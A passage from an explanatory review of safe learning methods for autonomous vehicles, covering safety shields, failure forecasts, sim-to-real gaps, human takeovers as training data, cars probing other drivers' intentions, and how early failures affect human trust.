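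Both results also required a close match between the safety check and the simulated world. Zoon's shields received the exact position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator rather than from sensors. They predicted the car's motion using acceleration figures measured on the same simulated Tesla. A shield on a real car would have to handle missed detections, worn brakes and wet roads.

After they finished training the network to keep its distance, Isele and colleagues tested it on a real car in Mountain View. The car had six lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, and three radars. The researchers do not report how many turns, takeovers or collisions there were, so the test shows little more than that the software could run on a car.

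### Learning from errors that never happen

If a shield blocks every dangerous action, the learner never experiences the consequences of those actions and so does not learn to avoid them. Zoon measured this by training some cars with a shield but leaving its interventions out of their training data. By the end of training, the shield was overriding about one action in three. With the shield removed, these cars averaged 1.1 collisions per kilometre, more than five times the rate of the learner that had never had a shield. The rate varied widely between runs, since a policy with no experience of danger may drive dangerously or too cautiously more or less by chance.

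Zoon supplies the missing experience by adding a fictitious record to the training data whenever the shield overrules an action. In that record, the car takes the forbidden action, receives a score of −1, and the attempt ends. The learner then treats the action much as it would treat a real crash. All the collision-free policies described above learned this way. Such training matters on a road because a shield may fail, and a car that has always depended on it would then be worse off than one that had learned without it.

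Zoon also changed the learning rule to penalise high estimates for forbidden actions. The resulting policies were faster, at 7.0 m/s, and had no collisions, but one training run failed numerically and Zoon had to replace it. None of the policies drove like a person. With a stationary car 140 m ahead, the best unshielded policy began alternating between accelerating and braking when it was about 50 m away, and was still about 40 m away when the attempt ended.

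Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested giving the learner an explicit forecast of failure. A separate network learns from earlier attempts to predict how many steps remain before the car hits something or leaves the road. It looks up to 60 steps ahead and gives a probability for each interval. The driving policy receives this forecast along with the usual information about its surroundings, but unlike a shield, the forecast cannot block an action.

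Keswani and Bhattacharyya used MetaDrive, another driving simulator, to recreate recorded traffic from two public collections. Waymo's scenes averaged 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians, and nuPlan's, all recorded in Boston, averaged 52 and 22. The cars trained on 5,000 scenes from one collection and were tested on 1,000 others. A collision or a departure from the road added 2 points to a penalty called the cost. For five algorithms designed to keep the cost within a limit, the table gives the average cost per test scene and the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, first without the forecast and then with it.

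| Algorithm | Cost, Waymo | Success, Waymo | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |
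| Replay of the recorded drive | 0.16 | 100% | 0.07 | 100% |

Only P3O improved on all four measures. Its average reward also rose, from 83.8 to 88.7 on the Waymo scenes and from 58.0 to 62.6 on nuPlan. TRPO-PID gained most on the Waymo scenes, where its reward rose by 59% while its cost barely changed. On nuPlan, however, the forecast more than doubled the cost of both TRPO-PID and OnCRPO. The forecast is therefore hard to recommend as a safety measure, at least until somebody can predict whether it will make a car safer or more dangerous on a given set of roads.

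Even the best policies were far from safe. The lowest average cost on the Waymo scenes, 1.15, is about seven times the cost of replaying the recorded drive. These figures cover only finished policies. Keswani and Bhattacharyya plot the cost during training as curves, without a total, so it is hard to tell how many collisions it took for the cars to learn.

### From the simulator to a car

Policies that work in a simulator often get worse on a real vehicle. *From Learning to Mastery* attributes this to differences in lighting, surface textures, sensor noise and how the vehicle responds to its controls. Keswani and Bhattacharyya reproduced part of the problem in simulation by adding random errors to the distance readings. The cost of the CPO policy rose from about 2 to more than 10, even at fairly low levels of noise. With the forecast, the cost stayed below 3 throughout.

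Performance can drop similarly when a policy moves to different roads. The OnCRPO policy trained on nuPlan without a forecast had an average cost of 1.56 on nuPlan and 7.61 on the Waymo scenes. Policies moved from Waymo to nuPlan generally did better, perhaps because the Waymo scenes are more varied. In all these cases the simulator, the car's physics and the format of its sensor data stayed the same, whereas all three change at once when a policy moves to a real road.

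Training directly on a real car avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but a person must end each attempt and return the car to a suitable starting point. Lee, Kwon and Seo (2024), in *Autonomous Algorithm for Training Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Human Intervention*, credit Kendall and colleagues' *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) with showing that standard reinforcement learning can teach a real car to follow a lane. This early demonstration involved a much simpler skill than crossing traffic, and it also showed how much human work the resets require.

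Lee and colleagues designed a car that can practise without a person repositioning it between runs. The learned policy drives until the car reaches a situation too unlike those it has practised in. A conventional rule-based program then takes over, finishes the route and drives to the next starting point. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train one network to copy the output of a second network whose settings are random and fixed. The copying error is small in situations that have come up often and large in new ones. The rule-based program takes over near the start of the route early in training, and near the destination later in training.

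The method also picks starting points of intermediate difficulty. The car learns little if it meets only familiar situations, but an attempt that leads straight into unfamiliar ones ends almost at once. The choice of starting points changes as the car improves.

All the experiments ran in the CARLA simulator, although the aim was to train real cars. The tasks were a detour, a roundabout and three kinds of junction without signals, among simulated vehicles that ignored traffic lights. A car that had to be reset manually after every attempt needed 600 resets on most tasks and 500 at the roundabout. The car that returned by itself needed between 47 and 104 manual resets. After training, it drove about as well as the manually reset car, reaching its destination in every attempt on the detour, 95% at the roundabout and 85% at the three-way junction. Most of the reduction in resets came from the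 rule-based program, since an earlier method in which the car also had to learn how to return needed between 176 and 570.

A car needed a manual reset when it collided, failed to reach its goal or could not get back to a starting point. Lee and colleagues do not count the collisions separately, so dozens of those 47 to 104 resets could have been crashes on a real road. The method also treats novelty as a sign of danger, which is only partly right. A car may be about to hit someone at a busy junction it has already crossed hundreds of times, while an empty car park is harmless even if the car has never seen it before. Lee and colleagues found high novelty when their cars got into unsafe situations, but they plan to study the limits of this measure.

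In mixed-reality training, a real car can have collisions without hurting anyone. It drives on an empty site while a computer adds virtual vehicles and obstacles, and the policy receives their positions as if the car's sensors had detected them. If the car drives into a virtual lorry, the program records a collision and the learner receives a penalty. Suppose the policy was first trained in a simulator where the brakes respond immediately, but the real brakes take 0.3 seconds. At 10 m/s, the real car travels 3 m further than the policy allows for and hits the virtual lorry. A few such failures can correct the policy. In trials, only a few mixed-reality runs have considerably reduced collisions.

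This closes the part of the gap between simulation and road that concerns the vehicle, but the people are still simulated. Unless the virtual traffic also appears in the camera images, the car gets no practice at detecting it.

### How a takeover becomes training data

A car learning among real people needs someone to stop its errors before they cause harm. In human-in-the-loop learning, the car also learns mainly from that supervisor's corrections. The method in *From Learning to Mastery* (Tianjin University, October 2025) learns from whether a person intervenes and what that person does, and it needs no score for speed, comfort or safety.

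The policy outputs an acceleration and a steering angle ten times a second, and the car carries them out unless the supervisor takes control. The supervisor can do so at any moment by pressing a button, turning the wheel or using a pedal, and the car then follows the supervisor's actions instead. A takeover therefore stops an error immediately, before the car has learned from it.

Suppose the car is catching up with a cyclist and the policy proposes going straight on, but the supervisor steers left. The program stores the situation and both actions, giving the supervisor's action a value of +1 and the policy's proposed action a value of −1. A neural network then learns to reproduce these values, and it can estimate values for other actions in similar situations, such as steering slightly less to the left.

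Most of the driving has no such label because nobody intervened, so the program fills in the missing values by working backwards. It sets the value of an action to the value of what the policy would do next, multiplied by a number slightly below 1. (This leaves out a small bonus for varied behaviour, which encourages the car to keep exploring.) With a multiplier of 0.99, going straight on is worth −0.99 one step before the takeover and about −0.90 a full second before. The car can therefore learn to avoid the approach to a dangerous situation as well as the last wrong move.

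Finally, the program changes the policy to favour actions with higher values. Once the policy steers around the cyclist, the next action is worth +1 instead of −1, and the values of the preceding actions rise too, so approaching the cyclist no longer counts as a mistake.

These labels are crude. A takeover to prevent a crash gets the same −1 as a takeover because the ride felt jerky. While the supervisor is driving, the policy keeps proposing actions, and the program labels those −1 too. If a proposed action matches what the supervisor does, the +1 and the −1 cancel out. The method also assumes that the supervisor always drives well.

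Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, describe a training program that allows for bad human advice. It estimates the value of both the person's action and the policy's own choice, and copies the person only where the person's action looks better. It also gives human guidance less weight as training goes on. They tested it with 40 people, some without a driving licence, at a driving simulator with three screens and a steering wheel. The simulated road had other vehicles and, in some attempts, pedestrians crossing it. The researchers conclude that the guidance made training faster and more effective without requiring any particular expertise. However, the estimates come from a network that is still learning, so the program is worst at detecting bad advice at the start of training, when it gives advice the most weight.

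The rules for transferring control also need care. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, a person took control by turning the wheel more than 5 degrees, and the learner regained it once the wheel had stayed still for 0.2 seconds. This works well enough in a simulator, but on a road, a driver who held the wheel steady through a bend could return control to the learner halfway round.

### What takeovers achieved

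The Tianjin researchers first tested their method in the MetaDrive simulator, with randomly placed obstacles and a supervisor at a racing wheel. The most similar algorithm without a supervisor received about 7,440 penalty points for collisions over a million training steps, and its finished policy reached the destination in 77% of test scenes. With a supervisor, who was in control for about 30% of the 50,000 training steps, the car received about 32 points and reached the destination in 83% of test scenes.

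The total fell this much because the supervised car needed only a twentieth of the practice and its collision rate per step was about twelve times lower. It still had about 40% more collisions than a person driving alone in the same simulator, who collected 23 points in 50,000 steps. Its finished policy had a success rate of 83%, well below the human rate of 97%.

Recordings of good driving could not replace the takeovers. A policy trained only to copy 50,000 steps of human driving never reached its destination in the tests. Wu and colleagues explain that small copying errors accumulate and carry the car into situations the human driver never got into, where the recordings offer no guidance. A takeover provides the missing data because it begins with the car in trouble and shows how to get out.

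The team then trained a real vehicle from scratch on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that happened to be there. Training ran for 100,000 steps, which is 2.8 hours at ten steps a second, although the researchers put it at about two. For the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at that rate, the vehicle drove randomly and needed frequent takeovers. By step 40,000 it could drive straight, but its speed still fluctuated noticeably.

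Around step 50,000, the researchers introduced more complex situations involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped. It had fallen again by step 60,000, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete its route without help. In later tests, it stopped for a crossing pedestrian, and on a route where it had not trained, it got through a junction with heavy traffic. Saving the harder situations for later probably protected people nearby, since the most erratic driving was over by then, although the campus was never completely empty.

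Of these experiments, *From Learning to Mastery* comes closest to showing that a car can learn from scratch on a road that people are using. But it presents the takeovers only as a curve and gives no count of takeovers or collisions on campus. The curve shows that the vehicle needed less and less help, but not how often a pedestrian's safety had depended on the supervisor.

At the collision rate from MetaDrive, 100,000 steps would have produced about 64 collisions. Nobody would have continued such a trial, so either the campus was much easier than the simulated course or the supervisor was much more careful with a real vehicle, or probably both. Collision counts from a simulator are therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a road, even when the method and the researchers are the same.

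### The second before the takeover

A supervisor cannot prevent what the car does before they take over. If they take one second to react to a mistake, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 15 m still controlled by the policy, which makes ten decisions in that time if it acts ten times a second.

Sideways errors leave even less room. A car pointing three degrees off course at 15 m/s drifts about 0.8 m to the side every second. If the car is 1.8 m wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so one second of reaction time uses up almost all of it. At 5 m/s, the car would drift about 0.26 m in that second. Human supervision is therefore much safer for a slow vehicle on a campus than for a car at ordinary city speeds.

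Supervisors can make up for their reaction time by intervening before they are sure that something is wrong. This protects people nearby but can mislead the car. If the car was about to brake anyway, an early takeover teaches it that a harmless approach was a mistake, and enough of these takeovers could make it very timid. Waiting for a clear error gives the car better information but leaves the supervisor less time to correct the error.

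The supervisor also has to stay alert while having less and less to do. The best-known failure is the fatal Uber test crash of 2018, in which the safety driver was inattentive. Wu and colleagues note that long supervision exhausts people, and in one version of their experiment the participants watched only 30 of every 100 attempts. For the rest, the researchers switched off the monitors and let the learner drive unobserved, which is possible only in a simulator. The campus trial in Tianjin lasted less than three hours, so it gives little evidence about whether a supervisor could stay attentive for weeks.

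### Scripted people and short trials

Programs controlled the other road users in the simulators. CARLA's autopilot drove the traffic around Zoon's car, and a car-following model controlled the drivers at Isele's junction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya started from recordings of real traffic and made the surrounding vehicles react to the learning car. But a program still generated those reactions, and nobody knows what the recorded drivers would have done if a learning car had pulled out in front of them.

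If simulated drivers always brake in time, a policy may come to rely on their braking and learn that pulling out in front of them is safe. Isele and colleagues discouraged such behaviour in one of their policies by penalising it for making other drivers brake, but a penalty does not teach the car what to do about a driver who is looking at a phone. Some people also behave differently because the car is a machine, for instance by stepping out to see whether it will stop, and a simulator includes these reactions only if its designers thought of them.

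The real-vehicle evidence is weak for different reasons: there are very few trials, and they seldom involve members of the public. Zoon wrote in 2021 that researchers kept proposing safe learning methods for real cars without testing any of the methods on a real car. The Tianjin trial has since put a learning vehicle among real people, but it relied on a supervisor for safety rather than a shield with a safety proof. None of these experiments combined an untrained policy with such a shield on a road.

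The trial was also much too short to measure safety. Even if the vehicle had no collisions in its 2.8 hours of training, its true average could still be about one an hour. The supervisor was also there to prevent collisions, so how often the vehicle would have hit somebody on its own remains unknown.

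## Experiments in which a car tests how other drivers will react

Experiments in which a car tests other drivers' reactions measure how quickly it works out what kind of driver it has met and how often the test ends in a near miss. Most of the evidence comes from simulated drivers.

### What waiting cannot reveal

Waiting does not show a self-driving car whether the driver beside it would make room for a lane change. If the car initially estimates the chance at 50%, its estimate will still be 50% after a minute of watching.

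A car can edge towards the lane marking to test whether another driver would yield. If yielding drivers slow down in response 80% of the time and unyielding drivers 20%, by Bayes' rule seeing the driver slow down once raises the probability that they are the yielding type from 50% to 80%. Seeing it a second time raises the probability to about 94%. If the driver doesn't slow down the first time, the probability falls to 20% and the car can stay in its lane.

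*Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a 2018 journal article, describes the usual alternative, in which a car predicts where other vehicles will go and plans to keep out of their way. It calls the resulting driving physically safe but defensive and opaque. In dense traffic, such caution can lead to the freezing robot problem, and it may contribute to complaints that robotaxis are too hesitant.

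### Three probes and eight drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that chooses moves partly for the information they bring. It tries to find out whether a human driver is attentive or distracted, and measures its uncertainty as entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log₂ b(φ)

Here φ is the driver's hidden state and b(φ) is the probability the car assigns to it. With two possible states, the entropy is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the car is certain. The planner looks a short way ahead for the actions with the highest expected score, which at each step is:

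H(b_now) − H(b_next) + λ · r_goal

In the lane-change example, either response leaves the car with odds of 80 to 20, which have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Edging over therefore gains 0.28 bits, while waiting gains nothing. r_goal rewards ordinary driving, including keeping clear of other cars, and λ sets its weight. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment. They wanted the car to keep avoiding collisions while probing, but a weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough gain in information can outweigh some loss of safety.

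To predict reactions, the planner assumes that drivers do whatever best serves their own aims, such as keeping up their speed, staying in their lane and avoiding collisions. The researchers estimated the weight of each aim from data on people driving in a simulator. To model distracted drivers, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. This model was therefore an educated guess, though the user study included people who were actually distracted.

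The planner produced three kinds of probe. On a motorway, the car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it or braked in front of a driver behind it, and at a junction it inched forward. Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 faced these probes in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They watched the road in some drives and played a game on a mobile phone in others. They also drove near a version of the car that observed them without probing.

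Averaged over the probing and observing versions, the car's estimate of the probability that a participant was attentive was 0.66 for attentive participants and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing separated the two groups significantly better than observing did. But the significance test used repeated measurements of the same eight young people, so it gives little evidence of how a wider range of drivers would respond. In the simulations with modelled drivers, a car that only observed sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive.

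The car also adjusted when participants were distracted, by returning to its own lane, braking less, or stopping at the junction and even backing up. These adjustments are reassuring, but they come after the probe has begun, and braking to test attention is most dangerous for the inattentive drivers it is meant to find. If a car slows from 15 to 12 m/s in one second, a driver behind who does not react comes 1.5 m closer in that second and 3 m closer in every second after it. If they start 15 m apart, they will collide after about 5.5 seconds unless the car speeds up again, so it has to recognise the lack of a reaction well before then.

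### A bonus for learning about the other driver

Sadigh and colleagues left open how to decide when probing is worthwhile, and they named safe exploration as a crucial problem. Chen and colleagues worked on both problems. Their robot car gathers information only where doing so helps it reach its own goal, and it has less incentive to gather information where a careful driver would hold back.

The hidden variable in their model is the other driver's intention, either aggressive or conservative, which they assume stays the same throughout an encounter. They also assume that drivers respond to what both cars have just done. Their recordings support the second assumption, because a model that ignored these recent actions predicted human acceleration poorly. Most of the improvement from adding them came from the last two steps.

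After each step, the car updates the probability of each intention by Bayes' rule. Planning perfectly would mean working out how every possible future response would change those probabilities and what the car should then do, which takes far too much computation. Chen and colleagues instead add a bonus for actions likely to change the car's estimate. The immediate value of action a in situation x is:

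β · p(x, a) · E‖b′ − b‖₁ + r(x, a)

The last term, r, is the ordinary reward for driving. The expression E‖b′ − b‖₁ is the expected change in the car's belief, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the two intentions. The constant β is the weight on information, and p is a safety probability.

In the lane-change example, when the car edges over, either response from the other driver moves one probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the other from 0.5 to 0.2. The total change is 0.6 in both cases, so the expected change is also 0.6. Waiting has an expected change of zero. Once the car is 95% sure that the driver is conservative, edging over has an expected change of only about 0.11, so the car has little incentive to keep probing.

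The safety probability comes from demonstrations by a human expert, whom the researchers told to drive carefully:

p(x, a) = (0.05 + n) / (0.05 + 5 + n)

Here n is the number of times the expert took action a in situation x. With no demonstrations, p is 0.05/5.05, or about 0.01. One demonstration raises it to 0.17, and ten raise it to 10.05/15.05, or about 0.67. In the example, the expected change of 0.6 adds 0.006 to the bonus with no demonstrations and 0.40 with ten, before the program multiplies it by β. The car starts by treating every probe as almost certainly unsafe and becomes more likely to try those that a careful driver has demonstrated.

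Despite its name, p measures how often the expert took an action, whatever happened next, rather than the chance of avoiding a collision. An action the expert avoided because it was dangerous gets the same score as a harmless one that never came up. Treating harmless actions as dangerous leads to too much caution, but the coarse description of situations can lead to too little. Chen and colleagues put all speeds from 5 m/s upwards in one category, so ten demonstrations of an action at 5 m/s would also make it count as fairly safe at 15 m/s, where the car needs nine times the distance to stop.

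The safety probability also does not rule out any action. It reduces the reward for gathering information but not the ordinary reward, so a car rewarded for saving time could still make a dangerous move to do so. Chen and colleagues prove that their car's choices come close to maximizing total reward on almost all time steps, which does not guarantee that the choices are safe. The proof also requires β to grow as the smallest safety probability shrinks, so that even the least safe action gets the full information bonus. A car that met this condition would lose most of the caution it was supposed to learn from the demonstrations.

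### Two hundred runs per scenario

Ten licensed drivers aged 22 to 30 supplied the data. Each drove eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively, which gave 160 recorded interactions at a lane change, an intersection and a merge. One of the experimenters drove the robot car as the expert. The participants were acting and decided for themselves what "aggressive" meant, so the recordings may exaggerate the difference between real aggressive and conservative drivers.

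Chen and colleagues then built six scenarios. In three, the robot car started slowly or far from the other car, so it had room to test the other driver's reactions safely. In the other three, it started fast and close. They ran each scenario 200 times, with a simulated driver who was aggressive in about half the runs.

Where probing was safe, both probing cars reached their goals significantly sooner than a car with no bonus for gathering information. Every method had a near-miss rate below 0.02, or fewer than four near misses in 200 runs.

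The car without expert guidance probed even where probing was unsafe. It reached its goal quickly but had many near misses, including more than 70 in 200 runs at the intersection. The guided car tended to wait and had significantly fewer near misses than the unguided car in all three scenarios. A simple rule that always probed for the first two steps and then went if the other driver slowed down also caused many near misses. The comparison between the guided and unguided cars is fair because Chen and colleagues chose the β that worked best for the unguided car.

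Nobody had a collision. With 200 runs per method and scenario, that is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1.5%.

The other drivers in these runs were simulated. They followed the behaviour model that the researchers had fitted to the recordings, and the robot car used the same model to predict them. The car had to work out which of two known types it was facing, but it never met a type missing from its model or a driver who switched between aggressive and hesitant behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that guidance makes probing much safer when the car's model of people is right. Chen and colleagues expected the method to cope with changing intentions and planned a study with human subjects to test this.

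### What a near miss is worth as evidence

*Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed the measure behind these rates, time to collision, as an objective scale of danger. Chen and colleagues take their one-second limit from Hayward's work, along with the comparison figure of 0.35 for daily traffic, which was based on films of a single urban site. They do not explain what the 0.35 counts. If it meant 0.35 per encounter, more than a third of ordinary encounters at that site would have been near misses, so staying below it would be a weak safety standard.

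Researchers have set the limit at different values. In *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Davis, Hourdos and Xiong describe a Swedish method that used 1.5 seconds before a collision, measured when somebody begins to brake or swerve. Researchers using it at an urban junction found on the order of one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts. They later had to account for speed when applying the method to rural junctions. With one second left and an instant reaction, a car closing on a stationary object at 5 m/s can just stop by braking at 2.5 m/s², while one closing at 15 m/s needs 7.5 m/s², yet a fixed limit treats both encounters as equally dangerous.

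Near misses do not reliably predict crashes. Davis and colleagues cite studies in which places with more conflicts had more crashes, fewer crashes or no clear difference. In their model, the number of crashes per conflict depends on how well people take evasive action. When a car tests how other drivers react, a near miss with an attentive driver is therefore much less likely to become a crash than one with a driver looking at a phone. A count of near misses in simulation leaves out this difference if the simulated drivers always respond as modelled.

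### Probing since 2025

Recent research often describes probing as dual control, in which a controller chooses actions both to make progress and to reduce uncertainty. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies the idea to joining a motorway, where other drivers' intentions may become visible too late. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes explicit dual control, which adds expected information to the car's objective as Sadigh and Chen did, from implicit dual control, which does not. The implicit controller plans for how its estimates will change, so it probes only when the information gained is likely to improve its driving.

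*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives an example of a short probe. A car on a slip road and another on the main road approach the merging point at about the same time. After 0.8 seconds, the merging car speeds up to see how the other responds. The other car yields, and the merging car concludes that the other driver is cautious. But speeding up towards the merging point also pressures the other driver to yield, so the merging car partly caused the response it treated as evidence of caution.

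In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) design a car's probing both to find out whether another driver's intentions are aggressive, neutral or cooperative and to steer that driver towards cooperating. At an intersection where neither car has priority, the car makes small forward moves to signal that it means to go first, and the other driver gives way.

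The program limits the risk of these moves by constraining the worst outcomes instead of the average. It simulates 100 possible futures for each kind of behaviour, and the average penalty of the worst five must stay below a threshold. If 95 futures have no penalty and five are crashes with a penalty of 100 each, the average of all 100 is only 5, but the average of the worst five is 100.

In 500 simulated runs per scenario, Chakravarty and colleagues' car completed 96% of merges safely, compared with 82% to 92% for three other methods, and 94% of crossings, compared with 78% to 88%. The method from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), which probes without a comparable risk limit, had the lowest rates. Chakravarty and colleagues' car merged in 2.0 seconds on average, while the others took 4.7 to 6.8. It also left an average gap of 7.6 m, compared with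 8.1 to 9.8 m for the others, and the researchers call this smaller gap deliberate and safe.

The success rates imply about 20 failed merges and 30 failed crossings. Chakravarty and colleagues report that in dense, very fast traffic the car sometimes misjudged an aggressive driver, committed to an unsafe path and crashed or failed to finish. The risk limit cannot prevent this if the simulated futures don't include what the driver actually does. The other drivers in these tests were all programs that reacted predictably to the probes, which should have made the task easier than it would be with people.

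### Live people, but not live probing

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) points out that researchers rarely assess such controllers from the viewpoint of the human drivers who encounter them. Studies of drivers mostly use simulators, presumably because tests with real automated cars are risky and complicated. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), 50 licensed drivers from New York met automated cars at a virtual-reality intersection. One of the cars decided when to yield by imitating how people had driven with each other, and it did not probe. The 2016 study, with eight participants, therefore remains the most direct evidence of how live drivers respond to a probing car.

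*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes an experiment in which pedestrians faced a real vehicle that sometimes did not give way. The aim was to keep people from learning that the car always stops and pushing in front of it every time. The vehicle treats a crossing as a repeated game. Every half-second it chooses between full speed and half speed. It becomes more likely to yield as it and the pedestrian get closer, but it is never certain to. The small chance that it will keep going gives pedestrians a reason to yield as well.

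The vehicle based each choice only on the current situation and kept no memory of earlier steps, so it negotiated with the person in front of it without testing their reactions or trying to learn anything about them.

For safety, Soni and Fox limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s and had the pedestrians place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. A person on board had to hold down a switch to keep the vehicle moving. Twenty-seven volunteers made 20 crossings each. When the vehicle and the pedestrian were in conflict, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time.

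The vehicle hit nobody, but the operator on board made three emergency stops. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. This is consistent with the fitted model, in which the pedestrians behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that this figure may be low because the vehicle was slow, an operator was on board and the model counted near-contacts as collisions. These results can't show how people would treat a car at 10 m/s.

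They do suggest that people will test the car in return. The car in the 2016 study backed away from drivers who seemed distracted. If drivers discover this, they can easily go first by ignoring the car, and a lack of reaction will no longer show that a driver is distracted. Experiments with short encounters, in which drivers have no history with the car, would miss this, as would any model in which drivers' responses to a test stay the same.

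### Experiments on strangers

A probe can be seen as a small experiment on someone who has not agreed to take part, and it may startle them. A driver who brakes hard for a nudging car could be hit by the vehicle behind, and a count of near misses between the probing car and the probed driver would not include that collision. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that some may react badly. A defensive driver might become more aggressive, which would make the road slightly worse for everyone nearby.

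The usual reply is that human drivers negotiate in the same way. Sadigh and colleagues begin their paper with a motorist who nudges towards the next lane to see whether another driver will make room. Drivers don't ask for consent before doing this, and traffic would often stall if they had to. A car that always waits also affects other people, because it delays everyone behind it and may tempt them into risky overtaking.

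This reply is convincing for a car that inches forward because it has a turn to make and can still stop, but much less so for a car that brakes to find out whether the driver behind is looking at a phone. A person who did that would seem reckless or hostile. The comparison with ordinary driving is also weaker because a company can put the same behavior into thousands of cars at once, and weaker still if the company records the responses to improve its software.

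The objection is therefore strongest against a car that is rewarded for gathering information for its own sake, because it may disturb people to learn something that makes little difference to its journey. Requiring each probe to serve the immediate manoeuvre would help. So would Chen and colleagues' approach of favouring probes that a careful driver has used in similar circumstances. This comes close to turning the reply about human drivers into a rule. But their standard of care came from one experimenter in a simulator. For public roads, a regulator would need to decide whose driving counts as careful and check that the demonstrations cover the speeds and distances at which the car will probe.

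Soni and Fox's volunteers signed consent forms and read printed instructions that contained no deception, and an operator was ready to cut the motors. The researchers suggest next testing in more natural settings, such as with delivery robots that meet members of the public who are not experimental subjects. Those pedestrians would not have the information about the machine that the volunteers were given, and some would be children or people who cannot easily step out of its way.

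## Laboratory experiments on early failures and trust

In a laboratory, researchers can decide when a machine fails, so they can test whether an early error does more lasting harm to trust than the same error made later. This matters for a car that improves with practice, because it makes most of its errors early. The clearest signs of lasting harm come from experiments in which people judged coloured images with help from an unreliable computer aid. In experiments with robots and simulated cars, trust often recovered within minutes.

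### What counting alone would predict

People lose trust faster than they gain it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to pick out which of two pictures they had seen before, with advice from a computer aid. Participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Correct advice raised the rating by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Wrong advice lowered trust least when it did no harm because participants ignored it and answered correctly.

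A failure therefore cost roughly three times as much trust as a success earned. A simple model with the same imbalance is:

trust = a / (a + b)

Both a and b start at 1, which puts trust at 0.5. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. After ten successes and two failures, a is 11 and b is 7, so trust is 11/18, or 0.61. The order of the successes and failures doesn't affect trust, because the totals are the same.

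The timing of the two failures does affect trust during the twelve encounters. If they come first, trust drops to 0.13 and then climbs to 0.61. If they come last, trust climbs to 0.92 and then drops to 0.61. Average trust is 0.41 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

A weight of 3 on failures is probably too high. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, participants' trust ended at about 57, 74 and 82 points with aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. On the same scale, the model predicts 44, 57 and 74 with a weight of 3. A weight of 2 fits better, predicting 54, 66 and 80. But if the weight is fixed, whatever its value, the final trust the model predicts doesn't depend on the order of failures and successes.

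If early errors do lasting harm, people must be doing something other than counting successes and failures. One likely cause is that they give up before they see the machine improve. Suppose a rider stops using a robotaxi once her trust falls below 0.3. A failure on her first ride lowers it to 0.20, so she stops at once. If she had instead had ten successful rides and then two failures, her trust would never have fallen below 0.5 and she would still be a customer. Fading memory can't explain the lasting harm, because it would make recent errors matter more.

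Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had a robot guide participants through a navigation task and measured their trust in a second round. A single failure significantly reduced trust. In a simulated emergency, half the participants reported less trust after the robot had performed poorly. Reported trust correlated strongly (0.745) with the decision to use the robot for guidance. These results show that early failures reduce trust, but testing whether they do more harm than late ones would require the robot to fail late for some participants.

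### Robots that become unreliable for a while

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants operate a robot in difficult scenarios, with its autonomous mode becoming unreliable at a different point in each. The drops in reliability affected how much participants trusted the robot, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed.

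The researchers also found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021) reports a consistent result from an experiment in which fifteen people carried a table with a robot. The eight who had no failures rated their trust at 4.16 on average, compared with 3.07 for the seven who had failures. The participants caused these failures themselves, for example by steering the robot too close to an obstacle, so the gap may partly reflect how well they got on with the robot to begin with.

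Bender and colleagues summarise the work on timing as showing that the earlier a robot becomes unreliable, the more it damages trust. This may be true of trust during a session but not of trust at the end. A later experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), measured trust while people were working with the robot. Early drops in reliability caused a loss of trust that questionnaires given after the run had not detected. Trust also had inertia, meaning it lagged behind changes in the robot's performance.

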